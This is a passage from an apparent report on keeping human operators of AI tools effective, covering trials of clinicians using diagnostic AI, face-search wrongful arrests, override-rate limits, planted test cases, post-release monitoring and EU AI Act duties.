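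Developers need to design the exported result as carefully as the screen. It could be a single file containing the probe image, the number of candidates and a statement that the search has not identified anyone. Such a file would have shown Fargo's detectives that West Fargo had searched with the photo on the fake identity card. It might not have helped Kimberlee Williams, whose name passed from one email to another before it reached the detective. A reference number that any police officer could look up would have helped only if someone had copied it along with her name.

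### Asking for the operator's answer first

An operator who writes down an answer before seeing the tool's can compare the two. Designers call a step like this a cognitive forcing function because it makes people think before they accept advice.

*To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested three of these steps with 199 people who chose ingredient swaps to cut the carbohydrates in a meal. Some had to answer before they saw the AI's suggestion, some had to wait for it and some had to ask for it. People relied on wrong suggestions less with these steps than when the tool only added explanations. But they gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced this reliance most, so a developer that chooses features by customer satisfaction would tend to remove them.

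Professionals reacted similarly in Fogliato and colleagues' *Who Goes First?* (2022), in which 19 veterinary radiologists read X-rays with an AI tool. Those who had to record a provisional answer before seeing the AI's advice were less likely to agree with it, whether it was right or wrong, and found it less useful. The extra step did not make them slower.

If answering first makes people resist all advice, its value depends on how good the advice is. Suppose it lowers the share of right outputs that operators accept from 95% to 88% and raises their catch rate from 20% to 50%. By the earlier formula for assisted accuracy:

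| Accuracy of the tool | Operator sees the output first | Operator answers first |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 87.5% | 84.2% |
| 70% | 72.5% | 76.6% |

With these invented numbers, the step raises accuracy only if the tool is right in fewer than about 81% of cases. A developer might still want the step for a more accurate tool if the errors it prevents are much more harmful than the errors it causes by leading people to reject good advice.

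*From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2026) compared the two orders among 70 American physicians, almost all in internal medicine. The tool was GPT-4 with a long set of instructions for working with a physician. The vignettes, marking scheme and one-hour limit came from Goh and colleagues' diagnosis trial.

In the AI-first group, physicians pasted the case into the system and read its suggestions before they answered. In the AI-second group, they first answered using ordinary resources such as Google, then pasted in the case and their answers, and then had to keep or revise those answers. The system could show where the physician's answers differed from the model's, with a short critique of each diagnosis, and physicians could then discuss the case with it.

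| | AI first | AI second |
|---|---|---|
| Physicians | 27 | 43 |
| Average score | 85% | 82% |
| Gain over ordinary resources (plausible range) | 9.9 points (4.7 to 15) | 6.8 points (4.0 to 9.6) |
| Average time per case | 631 seconds | 688 seconds |
| Would use the tool in their daily job | 96% | 95% |

Physicians using only ordinary resources scored 75%, and the model alone scored 87%. The 3-point difference between the AI-first and AI-second groups could have been due to chance, and the trial was designed to detect only a difference of about 10 points. On the final diagnosis and next steps, the parts of the answer that matter most to a patient, the AI-first group scored 8.9 points higher (plausible range 1.1 to 16).

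The trial gives some sign that answering first reduced accuracy, and none that it improved it. That fits the arithmetic above, since the model was more accurate than the physicians and those who relied on it more would tend to score higher. But Everett and colleagues planted no errors, so they could not measure how well either order protects against a wrong answer. The system did make some mistakes, such as treating a temperature of 99.6 °F as a fever, which a physician corrected.

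In the AI-second group, scores on the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases after physicians used the system and fell in 12. The overall gain compares the same physicians before and after, so a second look at the case may explain part of it. Excluding six physicians who did not follow the instructions, the AI-second group averaged 723 seconds, only about a minute and a half longer than the AI-first group.

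The AI-second order also had a flaw that a developer can fix. Everett and colleagues examined 58 cases to see whether the model's list of diagnoses was independent of the physician's. All three of the physician's initial diagnoses appeared in the model's list in 48% of AI-second cases, compared with 3% of AI-first cases. The model had received the physician's answer along with the case, with instructions to disregard it. A developer could instead send the model only the case, store its answer and then send the physician's answer for comparison. Otherwise the model may repeat a physician's mistake in what appears to be an independent opinion.

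The gain over ordinary resources was much larger than the 2-point gain in the earlier trial by Goh and colleagues, although the two versions of GPT-4 did about equally well alone. Everett and colleagues credit the tool's design. The physicians' experience may explain some of the difference, since only 8% had never used generative AI, compared with 32% in the earlier trial. Another likely reason is that the research team showed everyone how to copy the entire case into the system, whereas the physicians in the earlier trial wrote their own prompts. If so, much of the benefit came from removing the need for input skill.

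### Advice during the consultation

A live assistant gives the physician no clear moment to form an answer before seeing its suggestions. In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, 13 Spanish family doctors each held 20 spoken consultations with patients played by a language model. In about half of the consultations, a tool that transcribed the conversation displayed possible diagnoses, questions to ask and examinations to do. The cases were deliberately difficult, and the doctors could not look anything up, with or without the tool.

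The study has an unusually good control for over-reliance. The tool also produced suggestions during the unassisted consultations, but the doctors did not see them, so the researchers could count how often doctors made the same mistake as the tool without seeing its suggestions.

| When the tool's main suggestion was wrong | Consultations | Doctor's first diagnosis matched the wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|
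| Doctor saw the suggestion | 51 | 29 (57%) |
| Doctor did not see it | 47 | 19 (40%) |

The second row shows that doctors would probably have made most of the 29 errors without the tool, because the cases it got wrong also misled people. Automation bias therefore probably doesn't explain all of them. After adjustment, the difference was 17 percentage points, with a plausible range from 3 points fewer to 37 more, which suggests over-reliance but doesn't prove it.

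Consultations took about 35 seconds (10.7%) longer with the tool, and the doctors rated their satisfaction at 4.5 out of 5. The gain in accuracy came from the hard cases. In the hardest quarter, the share of consultations in which the doctor listed the right diagnosis rose by 44 percentage points, while in the easiest quarter it fell by 8. These figures probably exaggerate the contrast, because the researchers defined a hard case as one that doctors often got wrong without the tool, and some of those errors were due to chance. If the pattern is real, a developer could hide the suggestions until the doctor asks for them, but the doctor would still need the skill to notice that a case is hard. At least one author is affiliated with Medsys AI, the company that makes the tool.

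### Recorded checks and second readers

Software can also block the next step until the operator records a check. The weakest version is a click on "I have reviewed this". Penda Health's officers had to acknowledge every red alert, but experts judged fewer than a third of their responses justified. A better version requires information the operator can get only by checking. For example, ECG software could require the doctor to mark the irregular beats on the trace before it adds "atrial fibrillation" to the patient's file.

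For a face search, the useful check happens days later, when the detective asks for bank or phone records, so the software cannot require it before showing the result. The software could instead open a follow-up form for each name the detective exports, and block new searches if the detective leaves several forms empty. A detective could still enter something false, but the entry would leave a record that a supervisor or a court could examine. Nobody appears to have published a trial of such a form.

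A second reader helps most when the two readers make different mistakes. If each independently catches 40% of a tool's errors, together they catch 1 − 0.6 × 0.6 = 64%. If both miss the same errors, the second reader catches nothing new. The second reader should therefore not see the first reader's answer and, in a face search, should ideally look at evidence other than the face.

An AI model can serve as a second reader, but a copy of the model it is checking will tend to repeat that model's errors. Bokov and colleagues review systems in which several models discuss a case in the roles of different specialists. Giving a model a specialist's title does not reliably improve its answers, and pressure to agree can suppress a correct minority view. In one large comparison, these systems were only moderately more accurate than a single model and generated more than ten times as much text.

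Sending every case to a second person is expensive, so a developer can send only some. In the Swedish MASAI trial, software scored each mammogram from 1 to 10, and only those with the top score went to two radiologists. A developer can also send only the cases in which the operator and the tool disagree. In 219 of the 736 decisions in the CORA study, either the physician's first answer or the tool's was right, but not both. The physicians' final answers were right in 141 of these (64%), so a second reader would have to be right more often than that to improve the result. Choosing the tool's answer every time would have been right in 171 (78%).

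### Taking the operator out of the decision

If siding with the tool gives better results than the physician's own judgement, perhaps the physician should not make the decision. epocrates, a medical reference service, cites the review of 106 experiments on people working with AI, which found that working together improved results when people were better than the model, but that adding a person made results worse when the model was better. The pathology trial shows how this can happen, because the pathologists rejected far more of the tool's right diagnoses than they corrected wrong ones.

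Some evidence also comes from treatment. Medical Economics describes a 2023 randomised trial in which patients with type 2 diabetes used a voice-based AI to adjust their insulin. They reached their best dose in a median of 15 days, compared with more than 56 days for patients whose physicians adjusted it. Insulin suits this approach because patients can measure their blood sugar at home and soon notice a wrong dose, whereas a wrong diagnosis may stay hidden for months.

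In October 2026 Microsoft published a study in *Science* comparing its diagnostic system, MAI-DxO, with a group of generalist physicians. Both worked through simulated cases by asking for information and ordering tests. Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026) also presents the work, and EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) gives the results.

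| Cases | MAI-DxO | Physicians with references | Physicians without references |
|---|---|---|---|
| 304 complex cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* | 83% | 36% | 22% |

On a separate set of more typical emergency cases, MAI-DxO scored 80% and physicians scored 47%. A cheaper version of the system scored 81% on the complex cases.

This study is better evidence than a vignette test because the system had to decide what to ask. That answers one objection to removing the operator, that a model does well only when a doctor has already chosen the relevant facts. But the study did not test physicians who used the system, so it can't show whether they would have done better or worse than the system alone. It also compared the system with individual physicians, whereas a hospital would bring in specialists for cases this hard.

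The study also did not involve real patients. In a simulation, a request for an examination returns a finding, but in a clinic someone has to feel the abdomen and judge whether it is tender. The study did not measure the quality of treatment or later outcomes. The cases a leading journal publishes nearly always involve a remarkable disease, so they are a poor guide to how many needless tests the system would order for people with nothing seriously wrong.

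Microsoft plans a study at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston in which patients will interact with MAI-DxO and researchers will compare its assessments with those of physicians working independently. The study would test the system on real patients' accounts of their symptoms, but, as described, it would not test physicians using the system.

Those who favor keeping a human operator can cite Everett and colleagues' trial. In the earlier trial on the same vignettes, physicians using GPT-4 scored 16 points below the model alone. With the better design in Everett and colleagues' trial, the AI-first group scored within about 2 points of the model alone, a gap that could be due to chance. Removing the physician would then gain little and would lose someone who can examine the patient. This argument may weaken as models improve, because physicians will have more good advice to reject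 if a model scores far above them.

Someone also has to supply the inputs. Without a doctor or nurse, that is usually the patient, who is likely to be less skilled than the operator they replace. In the British trial, the models did much worse when members of the public described the symptoms than when researchers gave them the full text. MAI-DxO may ask better questions than those models did, but patients cannot report signs they have not detected, such as a heart murmur. Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors* (2026) notes that the model in another successful study worked from text alone, whereas clinicians also use images, sounds and nonverbal cues. David Reich, a senior doctor at Mount Sinai in New York who was not part of that study, thought its model was "possibly ready for prime time" and that the open question was how to introduce it in ways that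 improve care.

Exceptions are the other difficulty. A tool that decides routine cases alone has to pass the rest to a person, and no one will catch the errors it fails to pass on. In the pathology trial, people caught about 22% of the tool's errors. A tool that flagged half of its errors for an expert would improve on that rate, provided the expert got them right, while one that flagged a tenth would do worse. A developer can measure the share of errors a tool flags before release, using inputs collected by the people who will supply them in practice. Keeping the expert skilled is harder. Someone who sees only the exceptions gets little practice on ordinary cases, and the drop in detection among the Polish colonoscopy doctors gives some reason to worry that the expert's skill would decline.

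None of this supports removing the detective from a face search. The argument for removing a person applies only when the model is better than that person at the whole decision, and face-search software does only one part of it, comparing faces. In Angela Lipps's case, bank records placed her in Tennessee.

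## Monitoring operators after release

A test before release shows how one group of people used one version of a tool. After release, trained staff leave, new customers sign up, operators may lose skills they no longer practise, and the developer replaces the model. The developer therefore has to measure in the field whether operators still catch the tool's errors a year later. How much it can measure depends partly on its own earlier decisions, which it could change.

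### What keeps a developer from seeing operators

| Obstacle | Kind | What the developer could do |
|---|---|---|
| The customer runs the software on its own machines | Technical | Include a monitor that sends back totals, if the customer agrees |
| Anyone can download the model's weights | Technical | Almost nothing after release |
| A reseller builds the model into its own product | Technical and contractual | Require the reseller to measure and report |
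| The developer has promised not to keep data | Contractual | Count events, then delete the content |
| The contract makes the customer's use confidential | Contractual | Negotiate an exception for safety statistics |
| Privacy law protects patient records | Legal | Ask for totals instead of records |
| Rules restrict access to criminal records and open cases | Legal | Ask the police to review their own files and report totals |

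Open-weight release is the only kind that leaves the developer with almost no remedy. The developer can publish monitoring software with the model but can't make anyone use it.

A developer that has promised not to keep data can still count how often users change the output. While the software is handling a query, it can add one to the customer's total for that day if the user changed the output, then delete the text. The customer would have to agree to this, because even a total is information about its staff.

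Reporting totals instead of individual records also helps with the legal obstacles. American health privacy law generally lets a hospital share patient records with a contractor under a written agreement, but only as much as the task requires. A count of the outputs that operators changed contains no names or diagnoses. A police department can report how many of its last 50 face-search leads had other evidence on file before an arrest, without showing anyone a case file.

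When a model is sold through a reseller, the information needed for monitoring is split between two companies. A company that sells a medical device may see how clinicians use it but not notice that the underlying model has changed, while the model's developer knows about the change but never sees the clinicians. In an August 2026 discussion paper, the FDA asked for advice on how device makers should detect such changes, according to Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026). A contract could require each company to tell the other what it sees.

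### What AI laboratories learn from conversations

An AI laboratory that hosts its own chatbot can study its users' skill without having staff read their conversations. For its AI Fluency Index, Anthropic (2026) started from 24 behaviours that it associates with safe and effective use of AI, such as checking facts and noticing missing context. Its Claude models then searched 9,830 conversations from one week in January 2026 for 11 of these behaviours. The analysis contained no personally identifiable information.

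About 12% of the conversations produced an output such as a document, an app or code. In these, users were 14.7 percentage points more likely to clarify their goal than users in other conversations, but 5.2 points less likely to identify missing context, 3.7 points less likely to check facts and 3.1 points less likely to question the model's reasoning. People may check less when the output looks finished, which would be a form of automation bias. Anthropic also suggests that users may have checked the output elsewhere, for example by running the code, or that accuracy mattered less in these tasks.

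The other 13 behaviours take place outside the chat, such as considering the consequences of sharing the output. Anthropic calls them some of the most consequential. The study also didn't record which of Claude's answers were wrong, so it can't show what share of the wrong answers users caught.

Combining results for all users protects privacy, but a developer then can't tell which hospital has a problem. The developer could calculate the same percentages for each business customer that has enough users to keep the figures from exposing any one person.

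### Seven signals

| Signal | What it can show | What it can't show |
|---|---|---|
| Training completion | Who uses the tool without the required course | Whether the course helped |
| Input quality | Blurred photos, noisy traces, missing facts | Whether a better input was available |
| Time spent on an output | Outputs accepted too quickly for anyone to have read them | What the operator did with a longer time |
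| Override rate | The highest possible catch rate | Whether the overrides were right |
| Recorded checks | Whether someone skipped a step | Whether the entry is true |
| Complaints | Errors that somebody noticed | Errors that nobody noticed |
| Linked outcomes | Harm to the people affected | Often, what caused it |

Training completion is the easiest thing to check. GAO compared users with training records, and a police department can do the same at any time because Clearview shows the department's administrator every user's search history. This kind of audit log records who searched and when, but not whether the detective then asked where the suspect had been.

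Average time per output is a poor measure of care. In the pathology trial, pathologists were both faster and more accurate with the tool. A minimum time is more useful, because if nobody can read a heart trace in less than ten seconds, an operator who accepts the software's reading after two seconds hasn't checked it.

Complaints depend on people noticing errors. ECRI, a patient-safety non-profit, surveyed 124 people responsible for quality, safety, risk and compliance. Nearly a third had seen an AI output in the past year that they believed was wrong or misleading, and 9% reported that an AI error had reached a patient or affected care, according to AuntMinnie's *ECRI expands reporting network to track AI errors in patient care*. These are shares of respondents, so they don't measure how often AI tools make errors. A rise in complaints can be a good sign if it means operators have become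 better at spotting mistakes.

Outcomes are the most important thing to monitor, but developers rarely have data on them. Lunde (2026), in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, searched for trials of every AI device the FDA had cleared by December 2025. He found registered prospective trials for 34 of the 1,357 devices, and only three devices had studies of outcomes that matter directly to patients, such as deaths or readmissions. A face-search developer could get some outcome data more easily by requiring police customers to report every arrest that followed a search and ended without a conviction. Many of the people arrested would still be guilty, so someone would have to read the case files to identify the wrongful arrests.

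### The limit that an override rate sets

The override rate is the share of all the tool's outputs that operators reject or change. It is easy to collect, and together with the tool's error rate it puts a ceiling on how many errors the operators can be catching:

**catch rate ≤ override rate ÷ tool error rate**

Suppose a tool is wrong in 10% of uses and operators override 1% of its outputs. In 1,000 uses, there are 100 errors and 10 overrides. Operators can stop an error only by overriding the output, so they stop at most 10 of the 100 errors. At least 90 get past them, although someone else may stop some of these later.

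As before, the error rate has to come from field data. If it is really 20%, the same 1% override rate means that operators catch at most 5% of errors.

The override rate sets only an upper limit on the number of errors operators catch. With an override rate of 10%, they could be catching every error, or they could be catching none and overriding only correct outputs. In the CORA study, physicians answered questions about skin conditions with an AI tool. From the counts given earlier, their final answers went against CORA's in at least 98 of 736 decisions (13.3%), and CORA was wrong in 12.5%. But 67 of those 98 decisions rejected a right answer, and the physicians caught only 34% of CORA's errors. A developer with only the 13.3% and 12.5% figures might wrongly conclude that the physicians were catching nearly all of them.

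An override can also be the fatal mistake. A Tesla in Texas crashed into a home and killed a 76-year-old woman. The US National Transportation Safety Board found that the driver had overridden the car's driver-assistance system by pressing the accelerator all the way down, according to Law360's *Tesla Driver 'Overrode' Autopilot In Fatal Crash, NTSB Says*. A developer that simply encouraged more overrides could make its tool more dangerous.

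### How many cases experts need to review

Calculating a catch rate from an override rate requires knowing how many overrides were right and how many errors operators accepted. Experts can estimate both by reviewing a random sample of overridden outputs and another of accepted outputs. They shouldn't know which sample a case came from, because a doctor who knows a colleague rejected a reading may look harder for a fault in it.

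Suppose operators used a tool 10,000 times and overrode 1,000 outputs. Experts review 200 overrides and find that 120 (60%) corrected a real error, which suggests that operators caught about 600 errors. The experts also review 200 of the 9,000 accepted outputs and find nine errors (4.5%), which suggests that operators missed about 405. The estimated catch rate is 600 / (600 + 405), or about 60%.

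That estimate is imprecise because it depends heavily on those nine errors. The true share of errors among accepted outputs could plausibly be anywhere from 2.1% to 8.4%, which would put the catch rate between 44% and 76%. If the experts reviewed 1,000 accepted outputs and found 45 errors, the range for the catch rate would narrow to about 53% to 67%. Both catch-rate ranges leave out the smaller uncertainty about the overrides. At five minutes a case, the larger review would take 100 hours. A developer could manage that once or twice a year, but small clinics could not each do so.

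The developer can save some review time by checking a larger share of the outputs that are most likely to be wrong, such as those based on noisy traces, as long as it corrects for having chosen them more often. Checking only the cases that people complained about would miss the errors that nobody noticed.

RAPS reported that members of an FDA advisory committee suggested periodic review of chat transcripts for generative AI devices. The agency's August 2026 paper lists review of samples by clinicians as one option. Sample review suits tools whose input, such as a heart trace, an expert can examine again. For a face search, the reviewer needs the case file as well as the two photos.

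### Planted test cases

The developer already knows the right answer to a planted test case. Airports have used such tests for decades. Their software adds a stored X-ray image of a gun, knife or bomb to the image of a passenger's bag, usually in 1–4% of bags, and records whether the security officer reports it. The officer learns immediately whether the item was a test and, if so, inspects the image again without it. Officers also see threats more often this way, which should help them stay alert for real ones.

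The best evidence on whether the scores are meaningful comes from Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*. They analysed four years of records from a European airport, covering about 1.2 million planted images and 728 officers.

A score's reliability is the share of the variation between people that comes from real differences in skill and not from luck, such as getting easier images. Psychologists recommend at least 0.7 for a rough first indication, and at least 0.8 if the score has consequences for the person, such as compulsory retraining. Reliability grows with the number of test cases. If a score has reliability r, a score based on k times as many cases has this reliability:

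**new reliability = kr ÷ (1 + (k − 1)r)**

This formula fitted the airport's data well. The table shows the number of planted images each officer needed, averaged over the study's eight half-years.

| Reliability | Planted images per officer |
|---|---|
| 0.7 | 125 |
| 0.8 | 214 |
| 0.9 | 481 |

The average officer saw 345 planted images in half a year, enough for a decision about retraining but not for the highest standard. The number needed for a reliability of 0.7 rose from 93 to 189 during the study. By then, officers were finding more than 90% of the planted items, so their scores were too similar to distinguish one officer from another. They may have become more skilled or learned to recognise the images. Buser and colleagues advise airports to replace the easiest images when the average detection rate approaches 90%.

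The scores predicted how well officers found real objects. In 1,184 covert tests, officers found 79% of the prohibited items that people tried to carry through the checkpoint. An officer whose score on planted images was one standard deviation above average had about 1.5 times an average officer's odds of finding the item, which would raise the chance from 79% to about 85%. But officers found a larger share of the planted images than of the real items, so scores like these overstate how many real threats an officer would find. They are still good for comparing people or noticing a decline.

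An airport officer looks for an object, whereas the operator of an AI tool has to disagree with advice, so these numbers may not apply exactly. A bigger problem is that some operators handle too few cases. If 2.9% of cases are tests, as at this airport, an operator has to work through about 4,300 cases to see 125 tests. A doctor who reads 40 heart traces a day would reach that total in about five months, but a detective who runs four face searches a month would need 90 years. For rare tasks, the developer can measure the whole department, or test people away from their live work.

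### Planting errors in clinics and police stations

At an airport, a planted image of a gun disappears once the officer has responded, and the passenger loses a few seconds at most. But a false reading attached to a real patient's heart trace could lead to treatment if the nurse didn't catch the error. It is safer to add a complete case, either invented or long resolved, to the operator's worklist. The software reveals the test as soon as the operator commits to a decision and before anything enters a real record. This still takes time from real patients, so it is hard to justify when an emergency department is busy.

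In police work, a planted name could also spread. Kimberlee Williams's name passed through several inboxes before a detective applied for a warrant. A planted search should therefore return only photos of volunteers who have agreed to appear in it, and the software should prevent anyone from exporting the result. But the test then misses later steps, such as the check of bank records that would have cleared Angela Lipps. A department can test that check with a mock case file, though detectives will know they are in an exercise and will probably take more care.

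Staff should know that planted cases exist, as the airport officers did, but not which cases they are. However, Buser and colleagues warn that officers may assume a bag is safe once the system has told them that it contains no test image. A nurse could similarly dismiss a strange reading as only a test, so the clinic has to tell staff to treat every case as real until the software identifies it as a test.

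### Drivers who learned to satisfy the monitor

Carmakers monitor drivers more directly than most AI developers monitor their operators. Many new cars can steer and control their speed on some roads, but the driver has to keep watching and be ready to take over. If the car detects that the driver isn't paying enough attention, it gives a reminder, then stronger warnings, and finally slows down and locks the driver out of the driver-assistance system. A single company controls every step, and the whole sequence takes a minute or so.

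The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American insurers, and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology's AgeLab followed 14 people as they drove a 2020 Tesla Model 3 for a month. None had used partial driving automation before. Quartz reports that initial reminders became 26% more frequent between the first week and the fourth, while the rate at which they escalated fell by 64%. Sixteen alerts ended with the car locking the driver out of the system. The longer people used the system, the sooner they took their hands off the wheel again after an alert stopped.

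IIHS's *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems* reports that drivers had mastered the timing of the reminders, so Tesla would have seen a large improvement if it had looked only at escalations. The institute's president, David Harkey, commented that people will nudge the wheel if they are trained to think that's what attention means. The sensor also erred in the other direction, since in about half of the alerts the driver had at least one hand on the wheel but wasn't moving it enough.

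A companion study found that drivers were much more likely to check their phones or eat while using Volvo's Pilot Assist than while driving without it. One of the study's three groups was distracted more than 30% of the time throughout the month.

Neither result proves that monitoring is useless. The Tesla study had only 14 drivers and no comparison group without reminders, and the drivers might have paid even less attention without them. An eye-tracking camera should also be harder to get around than a sensor in the steering wheel. Still, misuse has continued. In September 2026, a member of Congress urged the US road safety regulator to act on it, according to Claims Journal's *House Democrat Urges US Action Over Sleeping Tesla Drivers* (2026).

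Developers of other AI tools can expect the same problem if they measure something an operator can produce without doing the job. An operator can press a button marked "I have reviewed this" without reviewing anything, just as a driver can nudge the wheel without watching the road. At Penda Health, an officer could clear an alert by adding a sentence to the notes. Planted cases are harder to pass this way because the operator has to find the error.

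### How medical AI is monitored now

In the United States, regulators are still working out how to monitor medical AI in use. The FDA's *Measuring and Evaluating Artificial Intelligence-enabled Medical Device Performance in the Real-World* (2025) asked companies, hospitals and the public which measures they use, what prompts a closer look and how users' behaviour affects a device over time. It also asked what training and design features had worked best. The University of Maryland's *New UMD-FDA Collaboration to Advance Evaluation of AI-Enabled Medical Devices* states that there are no standardised tools or datasets for this monitoring.

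The August 2026 discussion paper asked whether the FDA could accept more uncertainty about a generative AI device before approval in return for stronger monitoring afterwards. That exchange would do little to protect operator skill if the monitoring consisted only of rerunning the benchmark each year, because the model could keep its score while clinicians stopped checking its answers. The paper also asked how to divide monitoring between manufacturers, clinicians and hospitals. It is not binding, and comments closed in October.

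The most concrete project is a contract with ECRI from the FDA, which has authorised more than 1,600 AI devices. Yesil (2026), in *FDA Contracts Post-Market AI Monitoring Infrastructure*, describes a plan to recruit a group of American hospitals by March 2027, analyse 12 months of data from devices in use and post the results on public dashboards. Yesil says the project aims to catch integration errors and "algorithmic drift", a decline in the model's performance as patients or equipment change. ECRI could look for both without measuring whether clinicians catch the errors.

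ECRI's chief executive, Marcus Schabacker, seems aware of that gap. In a speech covered by Health Data Management's *ECRI says it will work with the FDA* (2026), he questioned how much protection a hospital gets from requiring a clinician to look at an X-ray that AI has interpreted. The hospital can confirm that someone glanced at the image and still not know how often its reviewers catch serious errors.

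Hospitals are also starting to compare results with each other. The Coalition for Health AI, an industry group, planned a registry feature that lets health systems share how AI tools perform locally, according to Fierce Healthcare's *CHAI embarks on post-deployment monitoring for AI as FDA oversight lags*. A catch rate would fit naturally among the measures they agree on. Fifty clinics with the same software could calculate one together even if each had too few errors to do so alone.

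### When monitoring becomes surveillance

Many of these signals record what a person does at work, minute by minute. Nurses and police officers may reasonably fear that a measure introduced for safety will be used to decide pay or dismissal. Some airports already reward or penalise security officers for their scores on planted images. Patients may also object if strangers at a software company read their records to check on their doctor.

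The objection is strongest against individual scores, which are often too unreliable to justify punishing anyone. By the airport's figures, a person needs to see more than 200 planted cases before the score is a fair basis for compulsory retraining, and few clinicians or detectives will ever see that many. Punishment would also make the scores less reliable, because an operator who loses pay for a low override rate can override more often, including when the tool is right.

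To decide whether a hospital is using its tool safely, a developer needs the hospital's total and rarely needs individual scores. The hospital can keep the details and use them for coaching. The contract can forbid the hospital from using the data to set pay or discipline staff, and can set a date for deleting it. In Germany, an employer with a works council generally needs the council's agreement before introducing technology that can monitor employees' performance, and a developer could ask for similar consultation elsewhere.

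Clinic totals do not protect the privacy of a clinic's only nurse, because the clinic's override rate is also the nurse's. The developer could combine the totals of several small clinics, but then it would not know which one needs help. It could also let the clinic test the nurse and send only a pass or a fail.

Police officers have a weaker claim to go unmonitored than nurses do, because their mistakes can put innocent people in jail. Logging each search and the evidence that followed it also protects careful officers, who can show what they checked. But the log creates a second privacy problem, because it contains the names of innocent people who resembled a suspect. A department should be able to audit the searches without giving every detective easy access to those names.

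### From a signal to a response

Monitoring prevents harm only if someone acts on the results, which is easier if the developer decides beforehand what will make it act. In the earlier example, the heart-reading software was wrong in 5% of uses and operators had to catch 60% of its errors, so they would have to override at least 3% of outputs, or 15 in every 500. The developer can set its threshold for acting at five or fewer overrides in 500 uses. About three in every 1,000 clinics exactly at the 3% minimum would fall that low by chance and trigger a false alarm.

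The rest of the procedure could look like this. The numbers are only an illustration.

| Stage | What triggers it | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Inquiry | Five or fewer overrides in 500 readings | The developer asks the clinic who checks the readings, and how |
| Retraining or redesign | Expert review puts the catch rate below 60% | The clinic trains staff or gives them more time, or the developer changes the tool |
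| Partial suspension | The clinic fails a retest or does not answer the inquiry | The software refers patients to a doctor and stops naming a diagnosis |
| Full suspension | A missed error causes serious harm, and the clinic has no working check | The developer turns the software off until the clinic has one |
| Public report | Once a year | The developer publishes the results |

The inquiry comes first because a low override rate can have an innocent explanation. The software may make fewer errors at the clinic because its patients' hearts are easier to assess, or a doctor may correct the readings in a separate record that the developer can't see. The developer should ask for a small sample of accepted readings and have a cardiologist check them.

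Retraining makes sense only if the operators lack knowledge. A nurse who can read a trace but has 30 seconds for each patient needs more time, and a nurse who can't find the trace on the screen needs a better screen. Whatever the remedy, the clinic should test the operators again afterwards, preferably with planted cases. Airports often require an officer whose score is too low to take extra training and pass a new certification before going back to the X-ray machine.

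A named person should have the power to suspend a tool. Schabacker advises hospitals to settle who has that authority before they introduce one. Someone must be able to override the tool on the spot, someone must be able to stop its use across a whole unit, and someone must decide when it is safe to start again. The developer should also name who can suspend the tool, and that person's bonus shouldn't depend on the sale. Partial suspension is usually the better first step, because patients may depend on the tool. A face-search company has less reason to wait. If a police department has arrested someone on a match alone, the company can block the department's new searches that day, and only investigative leads would be lost.

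A public report lets buyers, regulators and the people affected judge whether the procedure works. It is separate from any report the law requires, and it can give totals without naming small clinics. Too much secrecy would defeat its purpose. In November 2026, *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* (Hill and Parkinson, 2026) described crashes that appear in US government records, but redactions in those records limit what the public can learn from them. The report should give the tool's error rate in the field, the range of catch rates, and the number of inquiries and suspensions. It should also state how many customers the developer measured, because a developer that measures none will have no suspensions to report.

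## Who is legally responsible for operator skill

Most of the measures described so far are voluntary. As of December 2026, hardly any laws require proof that an operator can use an AI tool well. The European Union has written detailed duties, but most of them do not apply yet. In the United States, courts usually consider operator skill only after someone has been injured or jailed.

### Duties under the EU's AI Act

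The European Union amended its AI Act in July 2026 and postponed the duties for high-risk systems. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*, the duties will now apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems, including those for law enforcement, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products.

| Provision | Who must act | Duty | Status in December 2026 |
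|---|---|---|---|
| Article 4, AI literacy | Developer and deployer | Support the AI literacy of their staff | In force, in a weaker form since July |
| Article 13, instructions for use | Developer | Explain accuracy, limits and risky misuse | Starts in 2027 or 2028 |
| Article 14, human oversight | Developer | Design the system so that people can oversee it | Starts in 2027 or 2028 |
| Article 26, deployers' duties | Deployer | Assign oversight to competent people | Starts in 2027 or 2028 |
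| Article 72, monitoring after release | Developer | Collect and analyse data on performance in use | Little practical effect before the same dates |

Article 4 is the only one that already affects daily practice, and it covers all AI systems. It used to require companies to ensure, as best they could, a "sufficient level" of AI literacy among their staff. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) replaced this with a duty to "support the development" of AI literacy, under which nobody has to "guarantee any specific level" in any individual. Lawmakers cited the burden on small companies as one reason for the change. A hospital can therefore comply by offering a suitable course, even if some of its nurses would fail a test afterwards. The developer's duty covers its own staff and people who operate AI on its behalf, not a customer's nurses.

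The July amendment did not reword Articles 13, 14 and 26. Under Article 13, a developer's instructions to deployers will have to state the expected accuracy and the foreseeable circumstances that could change it. For a face search, the instructions should cover the effect of a poor probe image. They must also describe foreseeable misuse that could endanger people's health, safety or rights. But the instructions go to the deployer, and a detective who receives a name from another agency may never see them.

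If a system identifies people remotely from their faces or other biometric data, Article 14 requires the developer to provide for at least two competent, trained people to separately confirm an identification before the deployer acts on it. EU or national law can exempt the police from this rule if lawmakers consider it disproportionate. Even with this check, two people who compare the same lookalike's face with the same photo may make the same mistake.

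Article 26 will also forbid police from making a decision that has an adverse legal effect on someone, such as an arrest, based solely on a face search of recorded footage. The word "solely" could still allow police to act on a search combined with weak evidence, such as a lineup built around the search result.

Article 72 requires developers to check, throughout a system's life, that it still meets the Act's requirements. These include human oversight, so a regulator could reasonably ask for a catch rate, although the article does not mention one. The article exempts sensitive operational police data, which may include the case files a face-search developer would need. It is outside the postponed chapter, but it covers only high-risk systems, and the rules for classifying systems as high-risk are postponed. The Commission has until 2 September 2027 to publish guidance on monitoring plans.

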